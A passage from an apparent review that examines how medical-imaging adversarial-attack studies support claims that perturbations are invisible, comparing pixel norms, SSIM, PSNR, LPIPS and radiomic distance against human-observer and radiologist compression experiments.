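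The problem remains if a learned metric replaces SSIM, because a neural network that measures similarity can itself have adversarial examples. *IOI* (2024) lists attacks that use SSIM or LPIPS to limit visible distortion, and others that target a quality metric. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes an attack on a metric that selects which of two images is closer to a reference. The attacker changes the reference, within a small Lp budget, until the metric selects the other image. The paper proposes building the metric on a network trained to resist these changes.

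## How attack studies support the claim that a change is invisible

*Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025), a review for radiologists, warns of attacks that "may be imperceptible" to them. Attack studies usually support this claim with a small perturbation budget, a high SSIM or PSNR, or the authors' own impression of a few images, though some only assert it. A few recent papers, including one by Pal and colleagues and *When Background Matters* (2026), consulted people with medical training. The latter had three medical interns rate altered images.

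### The authors' own eyes

Gabriel and Yusuf call their perturbation budget of 0.021 "imperceptible to the human eye" based on visual inspection. They print clean and altered X-rays side by side, next to a map of the perturbation amplified ten times, but do not report how many people looked or how many images they viewed. The budget was the smallest they tried on an evenly spaced grid that runs up to 0.3, so they had no fainter perturbation to compare it with.

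Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, were well placed to test whether a change is invisible. They attacked a network that imitates human observers by judging whether a CT slice of a plastic test object contains a faint cylinder, 3 to 7 mm wide, and where. The network learned this from people who had rated each slice from 0 (no cylinder) to 3 (certainly a cylinder) and marked the centre of anything they found.

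Balli and colleagues define an imperceptible perturbation in the same terms, as one that leaves the human rating and the marked position unchanged. This definition is precise enough to test, and they could have done so by showing the altered slices to similar observers. The test would have been useful because a little extra noise can hide a faint cylinder from a person too. Instead they rely on example images, and their limit varies. They call a budget of 0.01 imperceptible in one example, budgets up to about 0.05 in the results, and budgets up to 0.1 in the discussion. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels on an 8-bit scale.

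### Six budgets in three specialties

Bortsova and colleagues also judged visibility by eye, but they varied the perturbation budget systematically and reported where the changes began to show. Their attacker cannot inspect or query the hospital's model, so they compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it also fools the hospital's model. The study tested this attack on models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, and the spread of breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes.

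In each specialty they ran FGSM and PGD at six budgets, from 0.01 to 0.06, on images scaled from −1 to 1. That scale is two units wide, so the budgets range from 1.3 to 7.7 of the 255 steps between black and white. The three joint first authors then compared a subset of the altered images at every budget side by side with their originals. They also calculated the mean SSIM over all the test images.

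At a perturbation budget of 0.02, or about 2.5 grey levels, the change was already visible in the X-rays, though "quite subtle". In the retinal and tissue images, changes were almost imperceptible at the same budget and became noticeable only at higher budgets. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that differences in colour, homogeneity, contrast and resolution could explain this.

FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, so its PSNR at a budget of 0.02 must be about 40 dB in all three specialties. At that PSNR, the change was visible in one kind of image and nearly invisible in the other two, so no limit on PSNR or an Lp norm could have separated the visible change from the others. SSIM differed between the specialties at equal budgets, so it reflected something about the images that the norms could not. SSIM was also higher for PGD than for FGSM in every specialty. PGD doesn't have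 to change every pixel by the full budget.

Bortsova and colleagues decline to infer visibility from the SSIM scores. They point out that SSIM has no accepted threshold for imperceptibility, and that anyone who proposed one would have to check it against human vision. They think the best method would be a blinded study with medical experts, but they consider this beyond the scope of their paper.

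Their own viewing has limits. They knew which image was altered, and blinding would have guarded against imagined differences. They give no detection rates, and the X-rays were only 256 pixels square, far smaller than a clinical film. Because they had the original alongside, "visible" here means visibly different from the original, and a radiologist who saw only the altered film might suspect nothing. Even so, their sighting is stronger evidence than Gabriel and Yusuf's failure to see anything. It takes only a few people noticing a change to cast doubt on its invisibility, but a sharper reader or a better monitor might reveal a change that a few people missed.

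Larger budgets also made the attacks in this study more effective. Against the X-ray classifier, FGSM lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.61 at a budget of 0.01 and to 0.55 at 0.02, where 0.5 is guessing. Against the retinal classifier, it lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.56 and 0.44 at the same budgets. Bortsova and colleagues chose 0.02 for the rest of their experiments because it transferred much better than 0.01 in most of the tasks and was the highest budget that still looked subtle in all of them. By their own account, then, the X-ray attacks in the rest of the paper are faintly visible. Their threat model allows for this, since it covers changes that look "very subtle or even imperceptible", but a very subtle change is not necessarily imperceptible.

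Bortsova and colleagues also shuffled each perturbation, moving its values to random pixels, and added the result to the images as ordinary noise. Shuffling doesn't change any Lp norm or the PSNR, apart from the effect of a little clipping at black and white. At 0.02, the shuffled noise hardly affected any of the classifiers, with AUCs of 0.85 for retinal images, 0.75 for X-rays and 0.87 for tissue. So two perturbations with the same norm and PSNR can have very different effects on a network. They don't report whether the shuffled and unshuffled versions also looked different to them.

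### Budgets without a scale

The finding that a change of 2.5 grey levels is visible on an X-ray is useful for judging other studies only if their perturbation budgets can be converted to grey levels, which is often impossible.

The usual cause is a preprocessing step. Image files load as values from 0 to 1, and many programs then rescale them to run from −1 to 1, which halves the number of grey levels that a given ε represents. If a paper reports ε = 0.02 without stating whether the attack ran before or after rescaling, the maximum pixel change is uncertain by a factor of two, and the lowest possible PSNR by 6 dB.

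Writing the budget as a fraction of 255 doesn't remove the ambiguity. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, used budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and report scaling all inputs to between −1 and 1. A budget of 2/255 is two grey levels on a 0-to-1 scale but one on a −1-to-1 scale, and they don't say which scale their budgets refer to.

| Study | Stated budget | Scale | Largest change in grey levels |
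|---|---|---|---|
| Bortsova and colleagues | 0.02 | −1 to 1, stated | 2.55 |
| Gabriel and Yusuf | 0.021 | full range, or values divided by about 0.225 | 5.4 or 1.2 |
| Curl and colleagues | 2/255 | 0 to 1, or −1 to 1 | 2 or 1 |
| Curl and colleagues | 32/255 | 0 to 1, or −1 to 1 | 32 or 16 |
| Balli and colleagues | 0.1 | 0 to 1, or −1 to 1 | 25.5 or 12.75 |

Whether Gabriel and Yusuf's claim is believable depends on which scale their budget of 0.021 uses. If it is 2.1% of the full range, as they write, their X-rays changed twice as much as those in which Bortsova and colleagues could see the same kind of one-step attack. If the budget applied to the normalised values, the change was about half of what Bortsova and colleagues saw, and it may well have been invisible. The 2018 pneumothorax study by Finlayson and colleagues has the same problem, since its budget of 0.02 could be equal to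 or double the one that Bortsova and colleagues found faintly visible.

### Reading invisibility off a score

Some papers treat a threshold on a metric as a guarantee that a change is invisible. *VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) tested vision-language models on altered radiology images, and searched for settings that kept SSIM at 0.85 or more, "ensuring imperceptibility". (Another passage says 0.85 or less, presumably by mistake.) The alterations include drawn arrows and mid-grey patches 32 pixels square. One such patch would be obvious on a chest X-ray, but on a 512 × 512 image it touches fewer than 1% of SSIM's windows, so the mean would stay above 0.99 even if all of those windows scored zero.

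*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) also reports an SSIM of 0.85 but draws the opposite conclusion. The paper presents 72,000 attacked images for testing software that detects AI-generated images. The 0.85 is the mean SSIM at its smallest perturbation budget, 8/255 on a stated scale of 0 to 1. According to the paper, a better SSIM or LPIPS score is evidence only of less measured distortion, not that people can't see the change, so it doesn't call its perturbations imperceptible at any budget. It describes the structural changes at 16/255 and 32/255, where mean SSIM fell to 0.63 and 0.47, as clearly measurable. These are not medical images, but two images that both score 0.85 may look nothing alike, which is a reason to distrust a fixed threshold in radiology as well.

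*Anti-I2V* (2026), which adds protective perturbations to photographs, uses SSIM and PSNR as its primary metrics of imperceptibility. Its own SSIM of 0.80 was the lowest of the six compared. The paper explains that the method alters colour in ways people notice less, and that these scores reflect human vision poorly. This may be right, but if so, it is hard to see why a high score would show that a change is invisible.

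A much higher similarity score is better evidence that a change is invisible. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) describes an attack on networks that turn raw scanner measurements into images of knees and brains. The attack changes the raw data slightly so that the reconstructed image contains a short white line that isn't in the patient. To check whether the input had visibly changed, the researchers converted the clean and altered data into images with a basic Fourier transform and compared the two. Mean PSNR was at least 50 dB in every experiment and mean SSIM was close to 1. They write that this suggests the inputs are visually indistinguishable.

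On an 8-bit display, 50 dB corresponds to a typical error of 0.8 of a grey level. If that error is spread evenly, like faint grain, it would be hard to see, and it is reasonable to infer that the change is invisible. But neither PSNR nor the attack's budget guarantees an even spread. The budget of 0.000001 is in units of the raw signal, so it doesn't directly limit the change to any one pixel. The 50 dB is also an average, with a standard deviation of about 6 dB, so some scans had a noticeably lower PSNR.

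Buğday and colleagues report in an appendix that, in their example images, the perturbations seemed easier to spot in scans from a single receiver coil than in scans from several. Yet for the network they tested on both kinds of scan, the single-coil knee scans had the better mean PSNR (55.6 dB against 50.4 dB), and mean SSIM rounded to 1.00 for both. This impression comes from a handful of pictures, but it conflicts with the PSNR ranking and with any claim that the visible perturbations are indistinguishable.

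The paper is more sceptical of the same metrics when applied to the reconstructed pictures. For one network on brain scans, the clean and attacked reconstructions had a mean SSIM of 0.98, but the paper notes that high similarity is expected when the inserted detail covers a small area. It concludes that standard metrics can't reliably detect the false details. The claim of invisibility concerns the basic Fourier pictures, which a radiologist would normally never see because they would read the reconstructions instead.

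### SSIM, PSNR and L2 in the same table

Many papers report several metrics together, which gives the impression that independent checks agree. Data from Curl and colleagues can test this. They calculated how strongly the metrics correlate across 3,500 attack configurations. These covered seven networks, seven attack methods and five budgets, on microscope, skin, eye and chest X-ray images, with each combination of the model used to compute an attack and the model that received it counted separately.

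For the transformer networks, SSIM had a correlation of −0.96 with the L2 norm of the perturbation, so a linear fit on L2 accounts for 92% of the variation in SSIM. The correlation was also −0.96 for the older convolutional networks. Ranking the configurations by PSNR necessarily reverses their order by L2 (rank correlation −1.0000), because PSNR is a decreasing function of the L2 norm. SSIM is not calculated from L2, but it tracks both measures here because it falls as an attack adds more noise.

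Because SSIM, PSNR and L2 come close to measuring the same thing, a table with good scores on all three is hardly better evidence that a change is invisible than a good score on one.

The correlation doesn't extend to every kind of attack. All seven methods spread noise over the image under a limit on the largest pixel change, and these limits vary by a factor of 16, so the size of the perturbation dominates every metric. Among attacks with the same limit, SSIM might add more information, as it did between specialties in the study by Bortsova and colleagues. For patches or brightness shifts, SSIM can diverge completely from L2. There is also less evidence than the number of configurations suggests. Curl and colleagues calculated the metrics once per attack and reused them for each model that received it, so there are at most 980 distinct sets of altered images.

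One attack study describes 2/255 as near-imperceptible and 32/255 as clearly visible, and says that high-scoring perturbations may be indistinguishable to radiologists and pathologists. No observer looked at the images to check these labels. The study also omits the scale, so the number of grey levels each label refers to is uncertain.

The study's main result is that attack success barely correlated with any of the three metrics across all configurations (−0.11 with SSIM, −0.04 with PSNR and 0.03 with L2). Success against convolutional networks that the attacker couldn't inspect stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget grew 16-fold. If this held generally, attackers would have no reason to risk a visible change.

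Curl and colleagues' finding that the perturbation budget made little difference to attack success probably doesn't hold generally. They used networks trained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet, with no further training on medical images, and counted every wrong answer on an altered image as a success. Networks that never learned the medical labels would often be wrong whatever the budget, even on unaltered images. For transformers on chest X-rays, success was 100% throughout, so there was no variation to correlate with anything. Bortsova and colleagues trained their classifiers for the task and found that the budget did matter. Under PGD, the X-ray classifier's AUC fell steadily from 0.65 at the smallest budget to 0.45 at the largest. They concluded that, for an attacker without access to the model, perturbations became visible before they became highly effective. Curl and colleagues'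 correlation between SSIM and L2 is more reliable, since it depends only on the altered images and not on the networks' answers.

### Limits on texture instead of pixels

One response to the weakness of pixel scores is to constrain features closer to what makes a scan look authentic. Radiomic features are numbers calculated from a scan's intensities and textures, such as how often certain grey levels occur side by side. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) introduced a distance between two sets of medical images based on these features. In tests on seven medical datasets, the distance between attacked images and a clean reference set could be used to detect the attacks and gauge their strength, although the paper describes the attacks as "practically imperceptible".

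In *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging*, Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues (2026) used this distance to constrain attacks. Their search keeps a population of candidate perturbations, built from wave patterns of different frequencies, and moves the candidates towards those that change the model's output most while keeping the radiomic distance small. When they required a distance of 0.05 or less, the attacks mostly failed. They conclude that radiomic realism intrinsically limits what an attack can achieve.

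That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The search doesn't use the model's gradients, which the most effective attacks rely on, and one method's failure to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists.

The radiomic limit of 0.05 is also not a measure of visibility. In the CT study by Balli and colleagues, successful attacks at a budget of 0.001 shifted one texture feature by about 35% on average, while most of the 93 features hardly moved. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget is about a quarter of a grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, too small to survive rounding. A strict radiomic limit could therefore forbid changes that no reader would see. It could also permit obvious changes, because many of these features don't depend on position. For example, turning a scan upside down doesn't change its histogram of intensities. The value of 0.05 may be a useful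 bound on texture, but like an SSIM of 0.85, it needs a comparison with human readers before it can serve as a limit on what a radiologist notices.

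## Experiments on when people notice small changes in photographs

Most experiments that compare metrics with human observers use everyday photographs and untrained volunteers. The experiment by Sen and colleagues is the most relevant to defining "imperceptible" because participants had to find the point at which a change first became noticeable. The same researchers also surveyed 32 attack papers, 27 of which measured perturbations with an Lp norm. Half of those 27 used norms because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

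### Raising a change until someone notices it

Each participant saw a 299-by-299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. They pressed the right arrow key to strengthen a change to it by one step and the left arrow key to undo a step. They submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. They had to remember the original, but could step back to see it again.

The experiment changed each photograph in ten ways. Two followed the perturbations that FGSM and PGD had produced against Inception V3, an image classifier. The other eight altered a fixed set of the pixels' red, green and blue values by one grey level per step, raising values that started below 128 and lowering the rest. The sets ranged from a single red value to all 268,203 values in the picture. Some formed a block in the centre, some were scattered at random, and one covered the animal's eyes.

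Sen and colleagues included four extra trials to check whether participants were paying attention. In these, the picture stayed clean until step 20 and then suddenly became very noisy. They excluded anyone who submitted a picture outside steps 18 to 22 in even one of these trials, which left 42 of the 68 online workers.

The researchers check whether all the changes that a given person only just notices in a given photograph have the same value on a metric, as they must if the metric measures visibility. If a change to the eyes became noticeable at a value of 5 and a change to the background at 9, a limit of 7 would allow visible changes to the eyes and forbid invisible ones to the background, and no other limit would work for both. The test doesn't require knowing the right limit in advance.

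One comparison among the eight artificial changes can test every L*p* norm at once. A change that shifts *s* values by *a* grey levels each has a norm of *a* · *s*^(1/*p*), so for any *p*, two changes with the same *s* have equal norms only when *a* is also equal.

In the cat photograph, people noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37 grey levels. The median was 62 when the same number of red values were scattered over the picture. A difference this large would arise in about one in 100,000 experiments if the two thresholds had the same distribution, so Sen and colleagues rejected every Lp norm as a measure of what people notice.

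Tests with the panda photograph produced two more counterexamples. People noticed a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels once it reached 31 grey levels, but a change to only the red of 288 pixels had to reach 57.5, although both alter 288 values. They also noticed a change to a central box at 6 grey levels, but the same change to the whole picture only at 9.5. No Lp norm predicts this second result, because any finite p implies a lower threshold for the whole picture, which includes the box, and L∞ implies the same threshold for both. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the box stood out against the black-and-white fur.

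Converting these medians into norms shows how badly each one fails. For a correct metric, the last row would read 1.

| Change to the panda at the median threshold | L1 | L2 | L3 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 scattered pixels, all colours | 8,928 | 526 | 205 | 31 |
| 288 scattered pixels, red only | 16,560 | 976 | 380 | 57.5 |
| Central box, 101 pixels square | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 | 6 |
| Whole picture | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 | 9.5 |
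| Largest divided by smallest | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 9.6 |

The L1 norm gives far too much weight to the number of values changed, and L∞ gives it none. The 3-norm falls between them, though in this example it is still off by a factor of three. It was also the least bad measure when Sen and colleagues pooled every participant and every kind of change. There is no reason to think that 3 is a constant of human vision, and a different mix of boxes and dots might favour a different p.

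SSIM failed the same test. Sen and colleagues calculated 1 − SSIM for the pictures people had submitted as just noticeably changed. On the panda, the values for FGSM noise and for the whole-picture change clearly had different distributions (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹), so no single SSIM cut-off would have marked the threshold for both. In the pooled comparison, 1 − SSIM also did worse than the 3-norm.

The norms that Sen and colleagues report for the two real attacks also show how faint a noticeable attack can be. For FGSM on the panda, the median L1 norm divided by the number of values gives an average change of about 4 grey levels per value. For PGD on the macaw, the median L2 norm corresponds to a typical change of only 2 grey levels, whereas the whole-picture change on the macaw had to reach about 8.5 before people noticed it.

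The setup may have made people unusually sensitive. They watched the picture change in place as they pressed the key, so flickering pixels could reveal a change. They also used their own screens and decided for themselves what counted as noticeable. These conditions affect the absolute thresholds, but they are a poor explanation for the gap between the eyes and the scattered dots, because the same people judged both on the same screens. However, everyone saw the trials in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected individual comparisons.

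### Equal distances and different objects

In an earlier study, *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked people what they saw in a picture instead of whether it had changed. The 399 online participants chose one of ten labels for tiny images of handwritten digits or everyday objects. One group saw the originals, and another saw ordinary attacks. A third group saw images that the researchers had designed to mislead people as well as the network, at the same or a similar distance from the originals as the ordinary attacks.

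| Distance from the original | Correct on originals | Correct on ordinary attacks | Correct on images meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4% to 5% of pixels, digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 on a 0-to-1 scale, objects | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, objects | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digits by hand. For the objects, the researchers used an algorithm that raised SSIM for the ordinary attacks and lowered it for the misleading images, within the same norm limit. People recognised far more of the high-SSIM images, so SSIM evidently captured some information that the norms did not.

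Two pictures can have a high SSIM but different content. When Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of two actors, the SSIM between the original and the altered picture was 0.95. Adding random noise to the original gave a lower SSIM, 0.87, even though the noise didn't change who was pictured.

These were large changes. An L2 distance of 6 on a colour image 32 pixels square is a typical change of about 28 grey levels per value, and an L∞ limit of 0.1 allows each value to change by up to 25.5. The participants who recognised 89% of the attacked objects could presumably see obvious noise. The study therefore tests something close to *no change in the reading* and provides little evidence about *no visible difference*. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller limit might make it impossible to mislead people, though it might also stop ordinary attacks from working.

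### Ratings from invisible to very annoying

Metrics look much better in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019). They ran six attacks at five strengths on 12 photographs, producing 360 altered images. Eighteen lay viewers in a calibrated room saw each altered image to the right of its original and rated it from 5 (imperceptible) through 4 (perceptible, but not annoying) to 1 (very annoying).

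Fezza and colleagues fitted a curve to each metric and measured its correlation with the mean rating. The correlation was 0.936 for SSIM, 0.962 for PSNR, and 0.977 for Most Apparent Distortion, the best of the 15 quality metrics. It was only 0.517 for L∞, and the researchers concluded that quality metrics are a solid alternative to norms.

As in the original test of SSIM, the correlations are high partly because the images range from those that look untouched to those that are badly damaged. A claim of imperceptibility depends on the one-point difference between a rating of 5 ("imperceptible") and a rating of 4 ("perceptible"). SSIM's predicted ratings were typically off by 0.42 points and those of Most Apparent Distortion by 0.28, so many viewers can still see a change that has a good predicted rating.

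PSNR also outperformed SSIM here, the reverse of the usual result for compressed photographs. All six attacks compute their perturbations from the network's gradients, and none of them places a box over part of the image. For attacks this similar, the total amount of noise may be enough to predict how bad a picture looks.

A metric can match human judgement only if people agree with one another. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, checked this with 20 students and researchers, who picked the five images closest to an original from up to 20 altered versions. On average, a participant's picks differed from the group's by 0.73 of a choice, less than the 1.18 for picks based on the L1 norm, though the test used tiny images.

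### Comparing network features instead of pixels

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by the activity they produce in a neural network. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) and found that network features matched people's similarity judgements much better than PSNR or SSIM did.

To calculate LPIPS, software feeds both images through a network trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet. At each layer, the network represents every position in the image by a list of numbers, one for each feature it learned to detect. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to more complex patterns. The software rescales each list to length 1, compares the two images' lists position by position, averages the differences over the image, and adds the averages from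 all the layers. As *AEROBLADE* (2024) explains, the original version also gives each feature a weight. Zhang and colleagues fitted these weights to human judgements.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, left out the weights and defined the distance d by

d(x, x′)² = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σᵢ ‖gₗᵢ(x) − gₗᵢ(x′)‖²,

where gₗᵢ is the rescaled list at position i of layer l, and Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer.

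Averaging over positions dilutes the effect of small patches, as it does in SSIM. Two lists scaled to length 1 can differ by at most 2, so each squared difference is at most 4. If a patch affected 1% of the positions in each of five layers, d² could not exceed 5 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.2, and d could not exceed 0.45, however visible the patch was. In a real network, each position in the later layers covers a wider area of the image, so a small patch affects more than 1% of those positions, but averaging still dilutes its effect.

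To test LPIPS, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then a second image for a second. The workers said whether the two images were the same or different. The pairs came from seven attacks, including some that warp the picture or change its colours, each at three strengths. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which gives a baseline for false alarms.

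For L∞ attacks, participants called 7% of pairs different at a budget of 2/255 (2 grey levels), 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. These rates form a rough psychometric function and suggest that lay people can often see changes at a budget of 8/255, which many attack papers use, in a one-second glance.

LPIPS calculated with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers, higher than that of SSIM or L2. The correlation was calculated from 21 data points, each an average over all the pairs from one attack at one strength. It therefore shows that LPIPS can distinguish generally conspicuous attacks from generally faint ones, but not how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular picture.

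### Why features passed one test and failed another

Sen and colleagues had also tried network features and found that they fitted human thresholds worse than any other kind of measure. The median distance between the network's features was 1.8 when people could just notice a change to scattered red dots on the macaw, but 13.6 when they could just notice the PGD attack.

The teams used different features, which is part of the explanation. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, which mostly serves to identify the object. LPIPS includes early layers that respond to the edges and textures a viewer might notice. Inception V3 was also the network the attacks targeted, so a large shift in its final features was almost inevitable. Laidlaw and colleagues did not target AlexNet, although two of their attacks used it to limit the perturbation.

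The two teams also set different standards. A correlation of 0.94 requires LPIPS to rise, on average, as attacks become more visible. Sen and colleagues' test requires every change at the threshold to have the same metric value, which is necessary for setting a limit.

The results for the two attacks limited by LPIPS suggest that it would fail this stricter test too. With both attacks limited to 0.5, workers called 9% of pairs different for one attack and 27% for the other, which Laidlaw and colleagues call imperceptible. The comparison isn't perfect, because 0.5 is a maximum and the less visible attack may have stayed below it. Even so, a researcher who reported only that LPIPS was below 0.5 could be describing either attack.

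The tasks also differed. Participants in one could see a flicker when they pressed a key, while in the one-second test a blank screen between the two images hid the flicker and forced workers to rely on memory. This probably helps explain why half the participants noticed FGSM at about 4 grey levels on the panda, while the workers called only 11% of pairs different at a budget of 4.

### Being swayed by a change without noticing it

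Some experiments measured whether a perturbation affects what people choose, which is a separate matter from whether they see it.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. The participants then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations added to the photographs pushed ten networks towards the wrong label and, at 32 grey levels, were deliberately large enough to notice.

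People made more mistakes on these images than on clean ones. The researchers also tested each perturbation upside down, to check that the noise wasn't just hiding the animal. Flipping a perturbation leaves all its norms unchanged. The flipped version caused fewer mistakes, although the difference was only borderline for spiders and snakes. In another condition, where neither label was correct, people chose the label the attack favoured more often than they would by chance. Elsayed and colleagues report that the perturbations generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

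In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 grey levels. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and had to say, for instance, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. At 2 grey levels, they chose the version that the attack had pushed towards the named object 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that the researchers had not used to create the attack chose that version 85.3% of the time. The human effect was tiny but statistically reliable across almost 400 people.

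People can therefore notice a change that barely affects their judgement, or be swayed by one they don't notice. The perturbations of 32 grey levels were visible but had little effect on the judgements of people with enough time. Those of 2 grey levels shifted choices slightly, although workers in the one-second test called only 7% of those pairs different, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. An experiment that finds no visible difference can't by itself rule out a small effect on judgement, and a shift in judgement doesn't prove that anyone saw the change.

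These experiments are weak evidence that invisible noise changes diagnoses. The question about omelettes has no correct answer, so even a very weak influence can change the choice. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to name the object instead, participants made relatively few errors, even with noise of 16 grey levels. Reading a borderline scan is more like answering the omelette question than reading a clear scan is, but nobody in these experiments had to weigh medical evidence.

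Other claims about shared human and machine perception depend heavily on the test. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give, even for images that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that people were partly making educated guesses from colours and a short list of possible answers. Agreement with the machine dropped to near chance when the researchers controlled for this. Many of these images looked strange even to a casual viewer, so the dispute has little bearing on small perturbations.

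In a control experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbed images with versions in which the same perturbation was flipped left to right. People judged the unflipped versions to be more distorted. The two perturbations had the same Lp norms and differed only in how they lined up with the picture, so Lp norms can't explain the difference in people's judgments.

### From photographs to radiographs

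The failure of the norms depends only on people looking harder at some places than at others, so it should carry over to medical images. A radiologist searching for a collapsed lung will inspect the edge of the lung more closely than the shoulder, but an Lp norm gives the same value to the same noise in either place. The panda's box is the closest match to a radiograph, since it changed all three colours together on a largely black-and-white animal. The result for the cat's eyes applies less directly, because it involved only red values and radiographs have no separate colours.

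The thresholds do not carry over to radiology. Except in Fezza and colleagues' laboratory and the brief-exposure experiment, most viewers used whatever screen they had, and they saw small photographs at a fixed contrast. A radiologist uses a calibrated grey display and can enlarge the image or raise its contrast by narrowing the window. LPIPS may also be unreliable on medical images, because it relies on features learned from colour photographs, and Laidlaw and colleagues validated it partly on colour changes. A network not trained on scanner noise may fail to distinguish harmless grain from a suspicious texture.

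Training could make radiologists more sensitive than these volunteers, because they know what normal anatomy looks like, or less sensitive, because they have learned to ignore grain. Radiologists might also miss a change that an online worker caught because they usually don't have the original image, whereas people in the threshold experiments could compare each picture with its unaltered version, directly or from memory.

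Results from photographs are better at casting doubt on a claim of no visible difference than at supporting it. If lay viewers often notice changes of up to 8/255 in a one-second glance, researchers should not assume that a radiologist who can zoom in on both images will miss them. Those viewers noticed changes of up to 2/255 much less often, but Bortsova and colleagues could see a change of about 2.5 grey levels on chest X-rays when they viewed them beside the originals.

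## Experiments on when radiologists notice compression in CT images

Radiologists have also taken part in threshold experiments, which were designed to study image compression. CT scanners produce so much data that hospitals have long wanted to store scans with irreversible compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some of the image data. Like an adversarial example, a compressed scan differs slightly from its original. Researchers showed radiologists thousands of pairs of original and compressed scans, asked whether they could see a difference, and tested whether a metric could predict their answers. These experiments provide the best direct evidence on how well experts detect small pixel changes, and the evidence most favourable to metrics.

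### The visually lossless threshold

A hospital could decide how far to compress its scans by testing whether doctors still reach the right diagnosis, but the acceptable level depends on the diagnosis. *Prediction of Perceptible Artifacts in JPEG2000 Compressed Abdomen CT Images* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of liver nodules. Earlier work had found that radiologists detect these just as well at compression up to 10:1, where the file is a tenth of its original size. It would take separate studies to establish whether radiologists can still tell what kind of nodule it is, or spot something unexpected elsewhere in the scan.

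Many researchers therefore preferred a stricter standard, the visually lossless threshold, which is the strongest compression at which readers still cannot tell an image from its original. Kim and colleagues argue that if readers can't tell the two apart, there is no basis for saying that the compression harms any diagnosis. Because the standard guarantees that compression won't change how people read an image, one experiment can cover every disease, but the guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

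*Assessment of visually lossless irreversible image compression* (2000) put the threshold at which most observers noticed compression between 8:1 and 16:1, with images at double magnification. In *Irreversible JPEG 2000 compression of abdominal CT for primary interpretation* (2007), Lee, Kim and colleagues had six radiologists compare 100 abdominal CT images with compressed versions. At 5:1, each radiologist called at most 3% of the pairs different, hardly more than for a control that changed no pixels. At 10:1, they called 95% to 99% different.

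The same compression ratio can degrade one scan much more than another, so hospitals wanted a score that software could calculate for each image.

### Three metrics and five radiologists

A group at Seoul National University ran most of the tests. In a study it reported in 2010, five radiologists judged whether 300 abdominal CT images, each compressed to one of five levels from reversible to 15:1, were distinguishable from their originals. The group compared their pooled answers with PSNR, MS-SSIM and HDR-VDP, a model of human vision that estimates the probability that a viewer sees a difference on a given display. The area under the ROC curve was 0.95 for PSNR, 0.96 for MS-SSIM and 0.99 for HDR-VDP.

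An ROC curve plots the share of visibly changed images that a metric correctly flags against the share of other images it wrongly flags, as the cut-off score varies. The area under the curve is the probability that the metric gives a worse score to a randomly chosen image with a visible change than to a randomly chosen image with no visible change. This probability was about 0.95 for PSNR. MS-SSIM was not significantly better than PSNR (p = 0.70), whereas HDR-VDP was clearly better than both.

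These areas depend on how hard the images are to sort. Any metric gives a reversibly compressed image a perfect score, because the image is identical to its original. *Objective index of image fidelity for JPEG2000 compressed body CT images* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2009) provides a baseline from 250 scans of the abdomen and lungs. The compression ratio alone, which contains no information about the picture, had an area of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for PSNR and 0.97 for HDR-VDP. *Predicting the fidelity of JPEG2000 compressed CT images using DICOM header information* (2011) combined the ratio with the thickness of the CT slice and reached 0.91 on abdominal scans. PSNR's 0.95 is less impressive when compared with this predictor, which uses no pixel data.

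### One cut-off for thick and thin slices

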